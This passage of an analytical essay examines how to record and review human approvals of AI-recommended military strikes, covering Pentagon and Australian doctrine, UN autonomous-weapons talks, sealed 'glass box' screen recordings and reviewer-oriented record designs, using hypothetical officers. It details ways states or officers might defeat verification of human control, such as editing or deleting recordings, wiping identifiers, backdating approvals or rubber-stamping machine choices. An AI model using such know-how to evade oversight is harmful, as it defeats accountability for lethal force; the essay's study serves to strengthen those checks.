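In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its joint targeting doctrine, the general guide to how the American services choose targets together. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a June Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, quotes from the new text, which is unclassified but not public. The doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop", with a person initiating actions. It also describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and states that the speed of future war may require fully autonomous systems.

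The latest public edition is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), so outsiders cannot check those quotations directly. A Joint Staff spokesperson did confirm to Bloomberg that the revision has a new chapter on AI and puts more emphasis on reducing civilian harm.

The US Air Force's *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026), a primary source, partly supports the Bloomberg report. It announces a new edition of the service's own targeting doctrine, released on 1 May. The new edition incorporates updates from the joint publication, including 50 revised definitions, and adds requirements on civilian harm. However, the announcement does not date the joint edition it drew on, so the changes may have come from the September 2024 update instead. The short entry on targeting does not mention AI, so the evidence for the AI chapter remains Bloomberg's reading and the spokesperson's confirmation.

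If forces did move from approval to monitoring, reviewers would have a harder job. A log can record when an approver acts, but someone monitoring a system may allow a strike by doing nothing. The reviewer would then have to establish what was on that person's screen throughout the period in which they could have stopped the strike. The log would have the same gap whether that person was satisfied with what they saw, distracted by another target, or looking at a different screen.

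The Pentagon denies that it is giving up human decision-making. An official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions", and the new doctrine warns against over-reliance on AI output. The doctrine also keeps commanders responsible for priorities, effects and timing whatever automated tool they use, which makes keeping evidence of what the tool showed them more important.

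### Australia's policy

The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (March 2026) covers all military AI, including software that only advises. The relationship between a system's inputs and outputs "must be traceable", and every outcome must be attributable to an identifiable defence official. A shared account like "Officer A" would be hard to reconcile with the requirement for an identifiable official.

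The policy also requires an "Accountable Officer" to record and accept a system's risks, limitations and controls. It requires documentation when responsibility for the system passes to another Accountable Officer or when the officer delegates authority. The policy's examples of Accountable Officers are capability managers, capability sponsors and design authorities, who are in charge of acquiring and maintaining the system. The person who approves a strike remains accountable for their own contribution, but the policy does not require a record of what they saw.

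These documents would help a reviewer most in the inquiry that follows a finding that the approver was denied the evidence. If Okafor's software had no connection to the analyst's database, the file on its known limitations might show who had accepted that and whether they had told the headquarters. The file would not help the reviewer tell Hale's case from Okafor's.

The Strategist's *Australian Defence AI policy risks writing modern EW out of the force* objects that traceability may also be difficult to achieve for systems that keep learning after delivery. Such a system may give a different answer to the same picture a week later, so an engineer could rerun an old recommendation only with a copy of the system from that moment.

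### International texts

Customary international law requires states to investigate war crimes that their own forces may have committed, and Additional Protocol I requires commanders to report breaches. The United States implements duties of this kind through its directives on the law of war and on civilian harm. The US Department of War's *DTM-26-001* (2026), a memorandum from June, cites both directives and the general instruction on managing records, which suggests that they were still in force then.

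The duty to investigate does not specify which records armed forces must keep. Non-binding guidelines on investigating violations, published in 2019 by the Geneva Academy and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), recommend that forces record their military operations so that investigators have evidence.

The 2023 Political Declaration on military AI, which the United States initiated and Australia's policy is meant to implement, is not binding either. Its signatories agree that the methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation of military AI should be transparent to and auditable by their own relevant defence personnel. This commitment does not extend to courts or outside inquiries, and its wording has the same limits as the Pentagon's "traceable" principle.

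A binding rule could come from the talks on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that 128 countries have ratified. In December 2025 the chair of the expert group circulated a draft of elements for a possible instrument. At talks before the group's March session, some participants objected that the draft omitted previously agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. By the end of that session, more than 70 states supported negotiating on the basis of the draft (WILPF, 2026). The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to a United Nations transcript (2026).

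The treaty's review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Instead, the expert group has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, including whether it should become a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed starting negotiations on a set of rules. The conference works by consensus, so any state could block the proposal, and activists blamed Russia and the United States for the weaker result, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

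States that want a traceability requirement therefore have until 2028 to get it into the final text. They would also have to decide whether it covers only what the machine did or also what it showed the people in charge. Because the talks concern autonomous weapons, even a strong clause might not cover software that recommends a house as a target and waits for an officer to approve the strike.

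## The case for sealed recordings of the approver's screen

A treaty could go much further than a traceability clause by requiring proof that a person controlled each attack. The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann described how this might work in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), a working paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts who want limits on military robots. They would ban weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves but allow remotely controlled ones. To tell the two apart, they would have armed forces record what the operator saw and did, and seal each recording so that any later change would show.

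### Why they check after the attack

The same drone can often work with or without human approval. If it can already find, track and prioritise targets, and needs only a "go" signal from a human, making it fully autonomous could be as simple as changing a software setting.

Gubrud and Altmann argue that inspecting the software beforehand would not be enough. Armed forces would find it far too intrusive, and it is "virtually impossible" to verify that no autonomous mode exists anywhere in the code. Gubrud (2014) pointed out in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* that even well-documented software can be very hard to read, and the owner may have deliberately obscured or encrypted it. Altmann (2024) added in *Verification Is Possible* that the owner could upload a different version soon after the inspectors left.

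Nuclear inspectors have an advantage over inspectors of AI systems because they can measure something physical. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes two missiles in Moscow's arsenal that looked identical from outside but carried different warheads. The treaty banning intermediate-range missiles covered only one of them. The paper finds no comparable method for AI systems. Research into how neural networks work internally has not yet produced evidence that experts everywhere would accept as conclusive.

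Gubrud and Altmann therefore propose that a state prove after each attack that a human controlled the weapon, rather than prove that the weapon has no autonomous mode. States would have some reason to cooperate, because the same evidence would let them refute false accusations.

### What the scheme records

Suppose a drone carries out the strike on the house, and Lieutenant Okafor controls the drone from a console. Gubrud and Altmann require an accountable commander, who authorises the attack, and an accountable operator, who controls the weapon. One person can fill both roles, as Okafor does here.

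A recorder at the console keeps the video and other data presented to Okafor and the commands he enters. A camera films the console from his point of view, including his hands on the controls. The recording also includes codes identifying the commander and the operator. These codes could be stored in physical keys that each of them must guard at all times, and the weapon will not work without the keys. The keys are much better than a shared account called "Officer A", although an officer could still lend someone his key. Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command, and claim only that the evidence can be made hard to forge.

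The state keeps the recording, and outsiders receive only its hash. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The calculation is quick, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the hash or to make a different file with the same hash. There are 2^256 possible hashes, or about 10^77, so a forger who kept altering the video would have no realistic chance of matching the original hash.

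A device called a "glass box" stores the hash with a time stamp of when Okafor ordered the attack. Gubrud and Altmann call the hash and time stamp together a "use of force identifier". The glass box's hardware and software designs are public, so other states can check that it does only what the treaty allows.

The drone also carries a glass box, which detects the launch of a missile, either by itself or through a signal from the weapon, and records the time and a hash of the drone's data. Immediately after the attack, the box on the console sends its identifier over the communications link, and the box on the drone stores a copy. The copy is evidence that this drone was in contact with this console at the time.

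An international treaty organisation would register the weapons. Its inspectors would periodically check that the boxes worked and download the identifiers, but would not take any video. Gubrud and Altmann argue that a thief who broke into the organisation's database would find only "strings of gibberish". That is true of the hashes, but the thief could still learn from the time stamps when each console had ordered an attack.

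Later, the organisation can ask for the original recording. Altmann proposes that it choose attacks at random or in response to suspicions, for example that a weapon reacted faster than a human could, or that a swarm split into more independent groups than the available operators could have controlled. He expects the organisation to wait for months, though probably not much more than a year, so that the recording no longer matters to the fighting. The organisation then recomputes the hash, and if it matches the stored one, the file is the one the state sealed.

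### One strike and four attempts to cheat

For Okafor's strike, the sequence might look like this:

| Time | Event | What the glass boxes or the organisation hold |
|---|---|---|
| 10:41:30 | the part of the recording that will be sealed begins | nothing yet |
| 10:41:52 | Okafor selects the house | nothing yet |
| 10:42:07 | Okafor orders the attack | console box: 7c1e, 10:42:07 |
| 10:42:09 | the drone fires | drone box: d05b, 10:42:09 |
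| 10:42:10 | the console's identifier reaches the drone | drone box: also 7c1e, 10:42:07 |
| three weeks later | inspectors visit | organisation: both hashes and both times |
| eight months later | the state hands over the console recording | its hash is again 7c1e, so it matches |

The hashes are invented and cut to four characters. Real hashes of that length would be useless, because there are only 65,536 possible values and a forger could soon find an altered file that matched.

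Now suppose that Lieutenant Hale's headquarters used the same equipment, and that a friend of his edits one frame of the recording to hide the yellow banner that warned of civilians. The organisation holds the hash 41f0, but the edited file gives e83b, so the organisation knows that this is not the file the headquarters sealed. It doesn't know which frame changed, who changed it or what the frame looked like before. The hash would also stop matching if an archivist converted the video to a newer format, even though the banner was still there, so the headquarters has to keep the exact original file.

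If the friend deletes the recording instead, no one can recover it from the hash. But the organisation still has the identifier, so the headquarters can't deny the attack, though it could claim that a disk failed. Neither the 2013 paper nor Altmann's article specifies a penalty for a state that cannot produce a file. Without one, a state might be better off losing an incriminating recording than handing it over.

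The friend might also try to wipe the identifier from the console's glass box before the inspectors come. The copy on the drone would expose him if the drone had survived. A hash chain, which the 2013 paper does not include, would offer further protection. *OmniEye* (2026) describes a system that analyses police body-camera video and uses such a chain. The software computes each entry's hash partly from the previous entry's hash, so if somebody removed the 10:42 entry, the next entry's hash would no longer match. A person who controlled the whole chain could recompute all the later hashes, so it helps a great deal if an outsider already holds one of them.

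The last attempt is a late approval. Suppose the drone fires by itself at 10:42:09 and Okafor presses the button at 10:43:30 to make the shot look approved. The console's time stamp is later than the drone's, so his command cannot have caused the shot. To hide this, somebody would have to tamper with a glass box or its clock.

But the clocks have to be accurate. In the genuine strike only two seconds separate the order from the shot, so if the console's clock ran three seconds fast, a proper approval would look like a late one. Time stamps are also better at proving a violation than compliance. An order that came after the shot cannot have caused it, but one that came before may not have caused it either, because the drone might have been about to fire anyway.

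### A faithful recording of a false screen

Sealing would give a reviewer screen recordings that neither headquarters could quietly alter. The recordings would show that the banner appeared on Hale's screen but not on Okafor's. Sealing might benefit the approvers as much as the reviewer. If Okafor's superiors later claimed that his screen had shown a banner too, the recording would prove them wrong.

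But a hash can only show whether a file has changed since it was sealed, not whether its contents are true. Okafor's recording shows a weapons store with a score of 91, and it would pass every check even though the weapons had left the house weeks before.

It also matters where the recorder gets its picture. The simplest method would be to have the targeting software save a list of everything it displays. Suppose Hale's software has a fault and draws the banner underneath the picture of the house, where he cannot see it. The software would save "banner displayed", and the hash would protect that false entry. Hale would look careless even though he never saw the warning. Gubrud and Altmann's camera would catch this fault because it films the console itself, as long as the film is sharp enough to read. It wouldn't catch false information that the software displayed correctly. In the 2025 theft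 from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, the people signing a transfer saw a false version of the transaction on their screens and approved it.

The camera films Okafor's hands and the console, so the recording doesn't show whether he was looking at the screen or took anything in. It also wouldn't contain the analyst's note about the two families. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) similarly argues that, in AI oversight in general, a tamper-evident log can show that nobody altered a record and still fail to establish the fact that matters legally.

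An armed force could use the same technique on the evidence it held. If it saved a copy of the analysts' database every hour and gave each copy's hash to an outsider, a reviewer could later confirm that the note was already in the database at ten o'clock. Gubrud and Altmann do not propose this. They want to know whether a human or a machine made the decision, and the note is irrelevant to that.

The sealed part of the recording also covers only the 37 seconds up to Okafor's order. Sari (2026), writing on autonomous weapons, argues that target selection is a process that narrows a pool of candidates in several stages, rather than a single choice. On that view, those 37 seconds come at the very end of the selection. The mistake that killed the families happened earlier, when someone or something classed the house as a weapons store and nobody corrected it.

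### The duty to hold fire

The 2013 paper also has a strict rule on fault, under which neither the commander nor the operator can escape responsibility by pointing to the system's technical limitations. The commander must have enough information to distinguish combatants from civilians, to determine that the military objectives outweigh the harm to civilians, and to comply with the rest of the laws of war. He must be able to do this "without relying on machine assessment, target recognition or preprocessing of raw data". If the system and his other resources do not give him enough information, he must hold fire. The operator must likewise refuse to use a system that does not give him firm control over what it attacks.

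Under this rule, a denied approver who fires is at fault, and that includes Okafor. Apart from the software's classification and score, he had only a picture of a house, and he could not tell from the picture that there were weapons inside. He should not have fired. Hale is also at fault, but for a different reason, since Hale disregarded a warning and Okafor relied on the software alone.

This argument has considerable merit. Okafor could decline to fire even though he could not read the note, and waiting a day to attack a building that threatens nobody usually does little harm.

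The rule also removes a bad incentive. If missing information always excused the approver, a commander would be safer from blame with a poor system than with a good one, and headquarters would have less reason to connect its databases.

The draft text in the UN talks contains a weaker principle. According to Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026), the text recognises that responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines. That prevents Okafor from blaming the software but leaves open which human is responsible.

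The hold-fire rule is difficult to rely on because an approver may not know that anything is missing. Suppose that Okafor also has a picture from yesterday and a report from a trusted informant who claims to have seen weapons in the house two days ago. The informant is wrong, but Okafor has no reason to suspect it. He has checked the software's answer against evidence he can judge for himself, and everything agrees, but he hasn't seen the note about the families, which is still in the other database.

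It is unclear whether Okafor now has "sufficient information", because Gubrud and Altmann do not specify whether that depends on the actual facts or on how things reasonably looked to him. If it depends on the actual facts, he does not have enough and is to blame for firing. But then no approver could ever be sure of complying except by never firing. This reading also conflicts with the Hostages judgment, which assessed Rendulic on the situation as it appeared to him. If it depends on how things reasonably looked, Okafor had enough and is not to blame.

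The second reading is much fairer, and the rule is still demanding. An officer who fires on a score alone is at fault, and so is one who relies on a picture he can see is five weeks old. The rule would excuse only gaps that a careful person in his position could not have noticed. A sealed recording would help because it would show whether the screen showed any sign of the gap.

The ban on relying on machine assessment is also hard to apply literally. Computers compress and often stabilise drone video before anyone sees it, so a commander barred from relying on any preprocessing could hardly approve a remote attack. A workable version would let the software flag the house but require the commander to confirm the target from evidence he can assess himself.

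Holding fire can also lead to deaths, for instance if the men with the van really are about to launch rockets at a town. The paper allows narrow exceptions for defensive systems, such as those that shoot down incoming missiles when humans are too slow to respond, but not for a commander who has two minutes and a poor picture.

The hold-fire rule applies to the commander and the operator, not to whoever bought targeting software that could not read the analysts' database. The paper does not excuse such people, but a reviewer who applied only this rule could blame Okafor without ever asking about them.

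### Cost and unsolved problems

Altmann considers the technical and financial obstacles small. Armed forces already routinely record their remotely controlled attacks, so they would only need to add the hash calculations, the glass boxes and a way to read out the results. The software for this is already widely used. He gives no cost figure, but expects the cost to be negligible compared with that of developing and maintaining the weapons.

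His claim about the software is well supported. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026), which concerns records of AI decisions, treats tamper-evident logging as an established technique that predates current AI systems. One large public use is Certificate Transparency, a system of open logs for the certificates that identify websites. The paper notes that tamper-evident logging at high speed is still an active engineering problem, but a console that orders a few attacks a day would hardly need that speed.

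The claim about cost is plausible for a large aircraft that flies for years, but more doubtful for cheap drones. Ukraine and Russia have both built and fielded more than a million drones, according to *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025), and they need that many to replace their losses. Registering and inspecting that many weapons would be an enormous job even if the glass boxes cost nothing.

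A drone that explodes on its target would also destroy its glass box. Altmann proposes that such a weapon send its data to the control station before the attack, and that the station compute and store both hashes. But then both hashes would come from the same place, so comparing them would reveal much less. He acknowledges that the rules for these weapons still need to be worked out.

Weapons with little or no data link are a related problem because they may leave no operator logs or video (Small Wars Journal, 2026). Missing records would not prove that the weapon chose its own target, since an enemy could have jammed the link after a human chose the target.

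Altmann also wants researchers to study cheating and countermeasures systematically. A state could cheat without forging any files by letting the software choose every target and employing someone to press the button each time. The recordings would be authentic and the time stamps in the right order, but human control would be a formality.

### Other ways to check

In *AI Verification*, Mittelsteadt (2021) disputes the premise that inspecting software is hopeless, arguing that inspectors need not read all of a weapon's code. A weapon consists of subsystems for navigation, communications, targeting, firing and so on. Inspectors could leave the secret ones closed and examine only a "verification zone" around the firing subsystem. The weapon would pass if they could trace every firing command to a human. If a command could come from a closed part, they would assume that an AI might have sent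 it.

Mittelsteadt suggests hashing the approved code so that inspectors could check whether the owner had changed it afterwards. He presents these ideas as possibilities for engineers to investigate, and he assumes that a sufficiently determined state could deceive inspectors. Verification can still be worthwhile if it catches cheating in time to respond, or makes a state unsure whether it could cheat undetected.

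His method might well answer Gubrud and Altmann's question about whether a machine can fire without a human. But it would not help distinguish Hale from Okafor, because both headquarters have the same software, which waits for a human.

Like Altmann, Kallenborn would check after the attack, but he would use evidence that the state does not control. Investigators can recover flight logs, images and video from drones that have crashed or been shot down. If a drone seems unable to receive remote commands, that is strong evidence that it operated autonomously, whereas the lack of a specialised AI chip is strong evidence that it did not. Kallenborn admits that military drones may have encryption or self-destruct functions that prevent such analysis. His evidence could expose a state that fabricated its recordings, but a wrecked drone would reveal little about what was on a screen at headquarters.

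### Political will

Altmann sees political will as the main problem. AMC Insights (2026), a publication from Uppsala University, reaches a similar conclusion from the history of arms control. It finds that the most durable verification regimes arose when adversaries had everything to lose from undetected cheating and no other way to discover it. It suggests that military AI may be approaching a similar point, and advises willing states to act without waiting for UN consensus.

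No treaty organisation exists to hold the hashes, and the UN talks are not due to finish until 2028. Altmann suggests that states could start earlier, voluntarily, with a trusted intermediary who would keep the hashes and confirm on request that a recording was authentic. A single country could also give its hashes to a court or to an inspector outside the chain of command. That would not satisfy its adversaries, but Hale's headquarters would find it much harder to edit out the banner before a domestic inquiry saw the recording.

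## The case for records built to answer the reviewer's questions

A court could be confident that nobody had edited a sealed recording of Lieutenant Okafor's screen, but the recording would not show whether the analyst's note about the two families existed, or why Okafor did not have it. Some researchers attribute such gaps to engineers deciding what to record before anyone has worked out what a reviewer will have to find. They would rather start from the finding, such as "this officer could not have known", and work back to the facts it depends on.

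### Reviewability

Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, took this approach from English administrative law, under which courts review the decisions of public bodies. The judges mostly examine how a public body reached its decision, not whether the decision was right. This includes whether the body considered all the relevant information and nothing irrelevant.

An organisation whose decisions are "reviewable" in this sense keeps records of the whole process, which Cobbe and colleagues divide into commissioning the system, building the model, making decisions with it and investigating afterwards. At each stage, the organisation works out who may have to answer to whom, then keeps information that is accurate, proportionate, relevant to that accountability and comprehensible to the people who will read it.

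For the decision stage, they recommend recording the model's inputs and outputs, what information users receive and how the system presents it. They consider it essential to record what actually happens, because daily practice tends to drift from the manual. A manual's statement that every officer sees the analysts' notes is therefore poor evidence that Okafor saw them.

Records from the commissioning stage could matter just as much to him. If a project board's minutes show that it dropped the link to the analysts' database to save money, the reviewer can question someone other than Okafor. Gubrud and Altmann's hold-fire rule would not have made that possible.

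Cobbe and colleagues also warn that incomplete records can mislead people about where a problem lies. A file containing only Okafor's screen and his click can mislead in the same way, because everything in it is about Okafor.

Reviewability is a method for choosing what to record. Its inventors deliberately did not prescribe a format, and they did not test whether it helps reviewers reach better findings.

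### When a record can settle a question

*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* sets a stricter criterion for yes-or-no questions about specific events. A record answers such a question only if some procedure could derive the true answer from its contents. If the contents are compatible with both yes and no, further study of them can't settle the question.

The paper argues that the record must include labels connecting the recorded events to the legal category at issue, which it calls "typing", and the relation between events on which the answer to the reviewer's question depends. For example, whether a human could have intervened depends on whether somebody had the authority and the time to stop the action, and a log of actions and times contains neither fact.

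In Okafor's case, the entries "note saved, 18:10" and "strike approved, 10:42" record only two events. To find that he was denied the evidence, a reviewer also needs a label identifying the note as a warning about civilians in this house, and a recorded relation between the note and Okafor's account showing that the account had no permission to read it at 10:42.

The same definition implies that a display record alone cannot reveal a denial. Okafor's screen would have looked the same if the analyst had never written the note, but the answer to "did the organisation hold a warning that did not reach him?" would have been no instead of yes. Any procedure that uses only the display record must give the same answer in both cases, so it must be wrong in one of them. A sharper camera or a hash would not help, because the screen showed no sign of the missing note.

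The two features are necessary but not sufficient, since a well-labelled record can still be false or incomplete. The paper proposes testing the criterion with three panels of experts. The first would judge cases from plain logs, the second from logs with relations, and the third from logs with both relations and legal labels. If the first panel did as well as the third on questions that depend on relations, the criterion would fail. When the paper appeared in July 2026, nobody had recruited the panels.

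### Ten questions for one decision

Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, sets requirements for the record of a single decision. A reader who has only the record and the items it cites should be able to do four things:

- explain why somebody made the decision
- see the limits on what others may rely on it for
- re-derive it, or see exactly why that is impossible
- challenge it

The record must also be true. In practice, the person deciding should make it when they decide, since a reader cannot tell a late but honest record from an excuse.

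Brandes derives ten questions from the four uses, including who decided, on what material and under which rule. Brandes argues that a reader who lacks the answer to any of them loses at least one of the uses. The question of what must stay true for the decision to hold would be particularly valuable in targeting. The classification of the house as a weapons store depended on the weapons still being there, and a file that recorded this would have given somebody a reason to check.

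To test automatic checks on such records, Brandes wrote three invented records and damaged them in 164 ways. An existing format check caught all 51 versions with a missing section but none of the other 113, which had faults such as empty answers or a rule citing evidence missing from the record. Three further checks caught the rest, but Brandes had designed both the checks and the damage. More informatively, a false record that reported a disagreement between annotators as agreement passed every check.

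Brandes also examined 25 real statements that online platforms had issued to explain why they had restricted something. The format has a field for why the item fell under the rule, but in 18 statements no free text gave that reason, or 24 on a stricter reading. One platform had filled a required field with "VIDE", French for "empty". The sample is small, and a language model graded it before Brandes checked the grades. Still, the results suggest that making "reason for approval" compulsory may not be enough to fix approval records.

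The ten questions cover the material somebody used to make a decision, but not what else the organisation had. Okafor's record could contain truthful answers to all ten without mentioning the note.

### Six questions against two

In *Brain API*, Chernov (2026) described a design for software that receives a goal, lists the possible ways to achieve it, removes those that break a policy and picks one of the rest. The software stores the options, the rejections and the reasons in a "decision artifact". Chernov compared this artifact directly with an admission log, which records a single request and whether the system accepted it.

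| Auditor's question | Decision artifact | Admission log |
|---|---|---|
| Did the system admit the request? | yes | yes |
| Which option did it use? | yes | no |
| What else did it consider? | yes | no |
| Why did it reject each rejected option? | yes | yes |
| Was an acceptable option available? | yes | no |
| Can an auditor re-derive the decision and check it? | yes | no |

The comparison is a good reason to store the rejected options. In the jeweller's case, a record that did so would have included the second candidate and his score of 0.83. Article 12(3) of the AI Act does not require records to include either.

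The score of six to two is weaker evidence than it appears, because Chernov chose the questions and a log of single requests cannot list alternatives that the system never received. The test covered ten decisions about computer configurations and involved no human approver. The design calls for a "context snapshot" of the conditions at the time of the decision, the part closest to a record of the evidence held, but the prototype did not store one.

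### Designs for recording approvals

In *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, Sharma and Shah (2026) propose an architecture meant to let an operator trace the chain of causes and delegated authority from a person's original goal to its effect on the outside world. Such a chain could show who had the authority to approve an action, but it need not include what was on the approver's screen. They evaluate the architecture by reasoning about it rather than by trying it on approvals.

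Industry guidance can have the same gap. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) quotes a 2026 standard from OWASP, a software security organisation, that requires audit logs to capture the approver's identity, the time, the details of the action and the outcome. Records for Hale and Okafor could fully meet that requirement and differ only in the names.

The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) keeps much more when a person changes what the software proposed. Its override record contains the original proposal, the changes, the reviewer, the reasons and the time. But Hale and Okafor changed nothing, so neither would have an override record.

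Papantoniou and Hilton (2026), in *ANASSA*, require that others can reconstruct how each human decision was made in a system for geographic analysis. They demonstrate their detailed design on a synthetic example. The broader framework has been used in a real supply chain, where work stops at certain points until a person approves it. *Agentic AI Orchestration Framework for Spatial Intelligence* (2026) reports that decisions there took 60% less time than under the earlier manual process, although the comparison had no controls. Faster approvals do not show that anyone could judge them afterwards. Nobody appears to have tested Sharma and Shah's architecture or ANASSA by giving reviewers real approvals and asking who was at fault.

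### Four records of the same moment

To distinguish Hale from Okafor, a reviewer needs to know what evidence the organisation held, what the approver could access, what was on the screen and what the approver opened.

An interface from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) illustrates the difference between the last three. A person has to approve an AI agent's sending an attachment to an auditor. The screen displays a statement that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows. The approver can open the two events behind that statement, and there is also a complete log. A record that said only "information available to approver" would not distinguish between the statement on the screen, the events one click away and an entry deep in the log.

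Of the four, what an approver could reach is the hardest to record, because there is no event to log when nobody tries to reach it. *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) proposes a permanent log of every retrieval, human decision and access denial. If Okafor had tried to open the note and been denied access, the log entry would be excellent evidence for him. But he never tried, because he did not know about the note. The reviewer therefore needs the permission settings themselves, and must also find out whether Okafor could have got the information by telephone.

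Another option is to record what information was missing. *Distance from the Truth* (2026), which is about vetting merchants, proposes a receipt that lists how each source responded and which fields were unavailable. The receipt in *The Delegation Blind Spot* (2026) has an entry for missing information, but the experiment on the receipt did not test that entry. It tested only one other field and had no human participants.

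For targeting software, the entry could be as simple as "analysts' notes: not connected". If the software had also displayed that line, Okafor would have known there was a source he could not see. His defence would be weaker, but he would have had a reason to phone someone, which would have been better for the families.

All four records must describe the same moment. Suppose an administrator gave Okafor access to the analysts' database at 11:00, after the strike. A reviewer who checked only the current settings would conclude that he could have read the note and was a careless approver. The note's save time can also mislead. If the database adds new notes to its search index only at noon, an officer with full permission could search at 10:42 and find nothing.

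Even with all four records, proving a denial is difficult. Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, distinguish the integrity of a log from its completeness. An unaltered log may still lack an event that nobody recorded. They sort claims into supported, contradicted and undecidable. In an invented case, a firm claims that a person approved every email with an attachment that its AI agent sent outside the firm in March. One email without a valid approval contradicts the claim. Another email remains undecidable because the firm lost the server's log for the relevant hour.

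"The warning never reached Okafor" is a similar claim, because it covers every route the warning might have taken. A single chat message could contradict it. To support it fully, the reviewer would need records of every channel, including conversations across the desk. The records can show that the software did not deliver the note, but the reviewer will probably need witnesses for the other routes.

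### What the patterns point to

Different kinds of fault leave different patterns across the four records. The table names the first person to question in each case, though that person may not be at fault.

| Pattern | What the records show | Whom it points to | What else the reviewer needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shown and overridden | the warning was on the screen and the approver went ahead | the approver | whether he had a good reason, how many such warnings he got each day, and whether his training explained them |
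| Reachable but unopened | the approver could have opened the evidence and did not | the approver, or whoever set the pace of work | the time available, the workload, the standing orders, and whether anything on the screen suggested that the evidence mattered |
| Held but unreachable | the organisation had the evidence, but the approver's account and tools could not get it | whoever controlled the access or failed to pass the evidence on | who knew about the gap, and whether the approver had a reason to ask |
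| Held by nobody | no record of the evidence existed anywhere in the organisation | possibly nobody, otherwise whoever planned the information-gathering | whether feasible checks would have found it |
| Displayed wrongly | the organisation held correct information, but the screen showed something else | whoever built, configured or maintained the display | whether anyone had reported the fault, and whether the approver could have noticed it |

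The last column is as important as the first two. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) treat overseers' training, time and resources, and the division of responsibilities, as conditions for effective oversight. They warn that a badly designed arrangement can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. Most of the facts about these conditions are in staff rosters, training files and orders, which are not part of the approval record.

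Hale's case is "shown and overridden", and Okafor's is "held but unreachable". Brandt left the notes tab closed, so that case is "reachable but unopened". Real approvals are likely to be messier because they involve more than one piece of evidence.

### One approval, four pieces of evidence

Suppose the software recommends a strike on a garage, which it has classed as a workshop for rocket launchers. The recommendation appears on Captain Moreau's screen at 16:17:40 on 14 March, and she approves it at 16:20:05. The strike kills several people who were sheltering inside. The reviewer has all four records and compiles this table:

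| Evidence | Held at 16:20:05? | Could Moreau reach it? | On her screen | Opened? | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A colleague rejected the same target because of washing on the roof | yes, since 12 March, 09:14 | yes, in a tab | only the tab's label, "history (2)" | no | reachable but unopened |
| An informant reported that families sheltered in the garage during shelling | yes, since 13 March, 21:05 | no, her account had no permission | nothing | no | held but unreachable |
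| The picture of the garage dated from 22 February | yes, in the image file | no, she could see only the label | "14 March" | not applicable | displayed wrongly |
| Another family arrived at 15:30 that day | no | no | nothing | no | held by nobody |

From the display record alone, Moreau had that day's picture and left a tab closed. She looks careless, and the reviewer might stop there.

The other records show that the closed tab was one of several failures, and that the wrong date partly explains it. An officer who believes a picture is a few hours old has less reason to look up what a colleague thought two days ago. But the tab still matters, because washing on the roof suggests people live there. Whether she should have opened it depends on her orders and on what else she had to do in those 145 seconds.

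The reviewer also has to question other people, including whoever received the informant's report without passing it on and whoever was responsible for the date label. If the software showed the date staff uploaded a picture rather than the date a drone took it, the same fault may have misled every approver who used the system that week. And if a drone was free at 15:30 and nobody sent it to check the garage, someone may be to blame for the fourth row too.

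Moreau was denied the informant's report and the true date, and she may also have been careless about the tab. It would therefore be a mistake to classify her only as careless or only as denied information.

### What it would cost

Screen recordings take little storage space. If a recording uses 5 megabits per second, Moreau's 145 seconds come to about 90 megabytes. A headquarters with 200 approvals of that length each day would need about 6.6 terabytes a year, which fits on one large hard drive.

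Recording the evidence the organisation held is more expensive, and the cost depends a lot on the method. Suppose the analysts' database holds two terabytes. Copying all of it every hour would add 48 terabytes a day. If 1% of the data changes each day and the database keeps the old version of each changed entry with its time, it would add only about 20 gigabytes a day. The organisation would also need a history of permissions and of the search index. It might have to rebuild older databases that overwrite their entries, which could cost much more than the storage.

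When a setting or rule affects a decision, recording it at the time is safer than reconstructing it later. *CATP* (2026), a design for authorising AI agents' actions, takes the policy reference from the entry made at the time of the decision, never from the current policy file. Its receipts still cannot prove that the computer producing them was trustworthy.

Replaying the software is another problem. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a framework for finding gaps in compliance with the AI Act, flags logs that don't link a result to the system version needed to reproduce it. But a version number is useful only if somebody has kept that version, its settings and the inputs. A vendor may have withdrawn the old model by the time an inquiry begins. Chernov re-derived all ten decisions from their records, but only by picking the top-ranked acceptable option from a stored list, without recalculating the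 ranking.

If the organisation saves the software's output, a reviewer can see that Okafor's screen showed a score of 91 without running a replay. A replay is useful for testing whether the software would have raised a warning if it had received the analyst's note. If it would not have, connecting the databases might have made no difference. A replay on a newer model would be weak evidence, because the update may have changed how the software treats such notes.

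Cobbe and colleagues point out that recording everything can require vast storage, threaten people's privacy and overwhelm reviewers with material they cannot use. A headquarters could instead keep the histories of its databases and extract only the entries about a particular target when a case arises. It should also decide in advance which sources an approver ought to have. Otherwise a reviewer who already knows that people died in the garage will search thousands of old reports and probably find one that looks like a warning.

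## The case against relying on approval records

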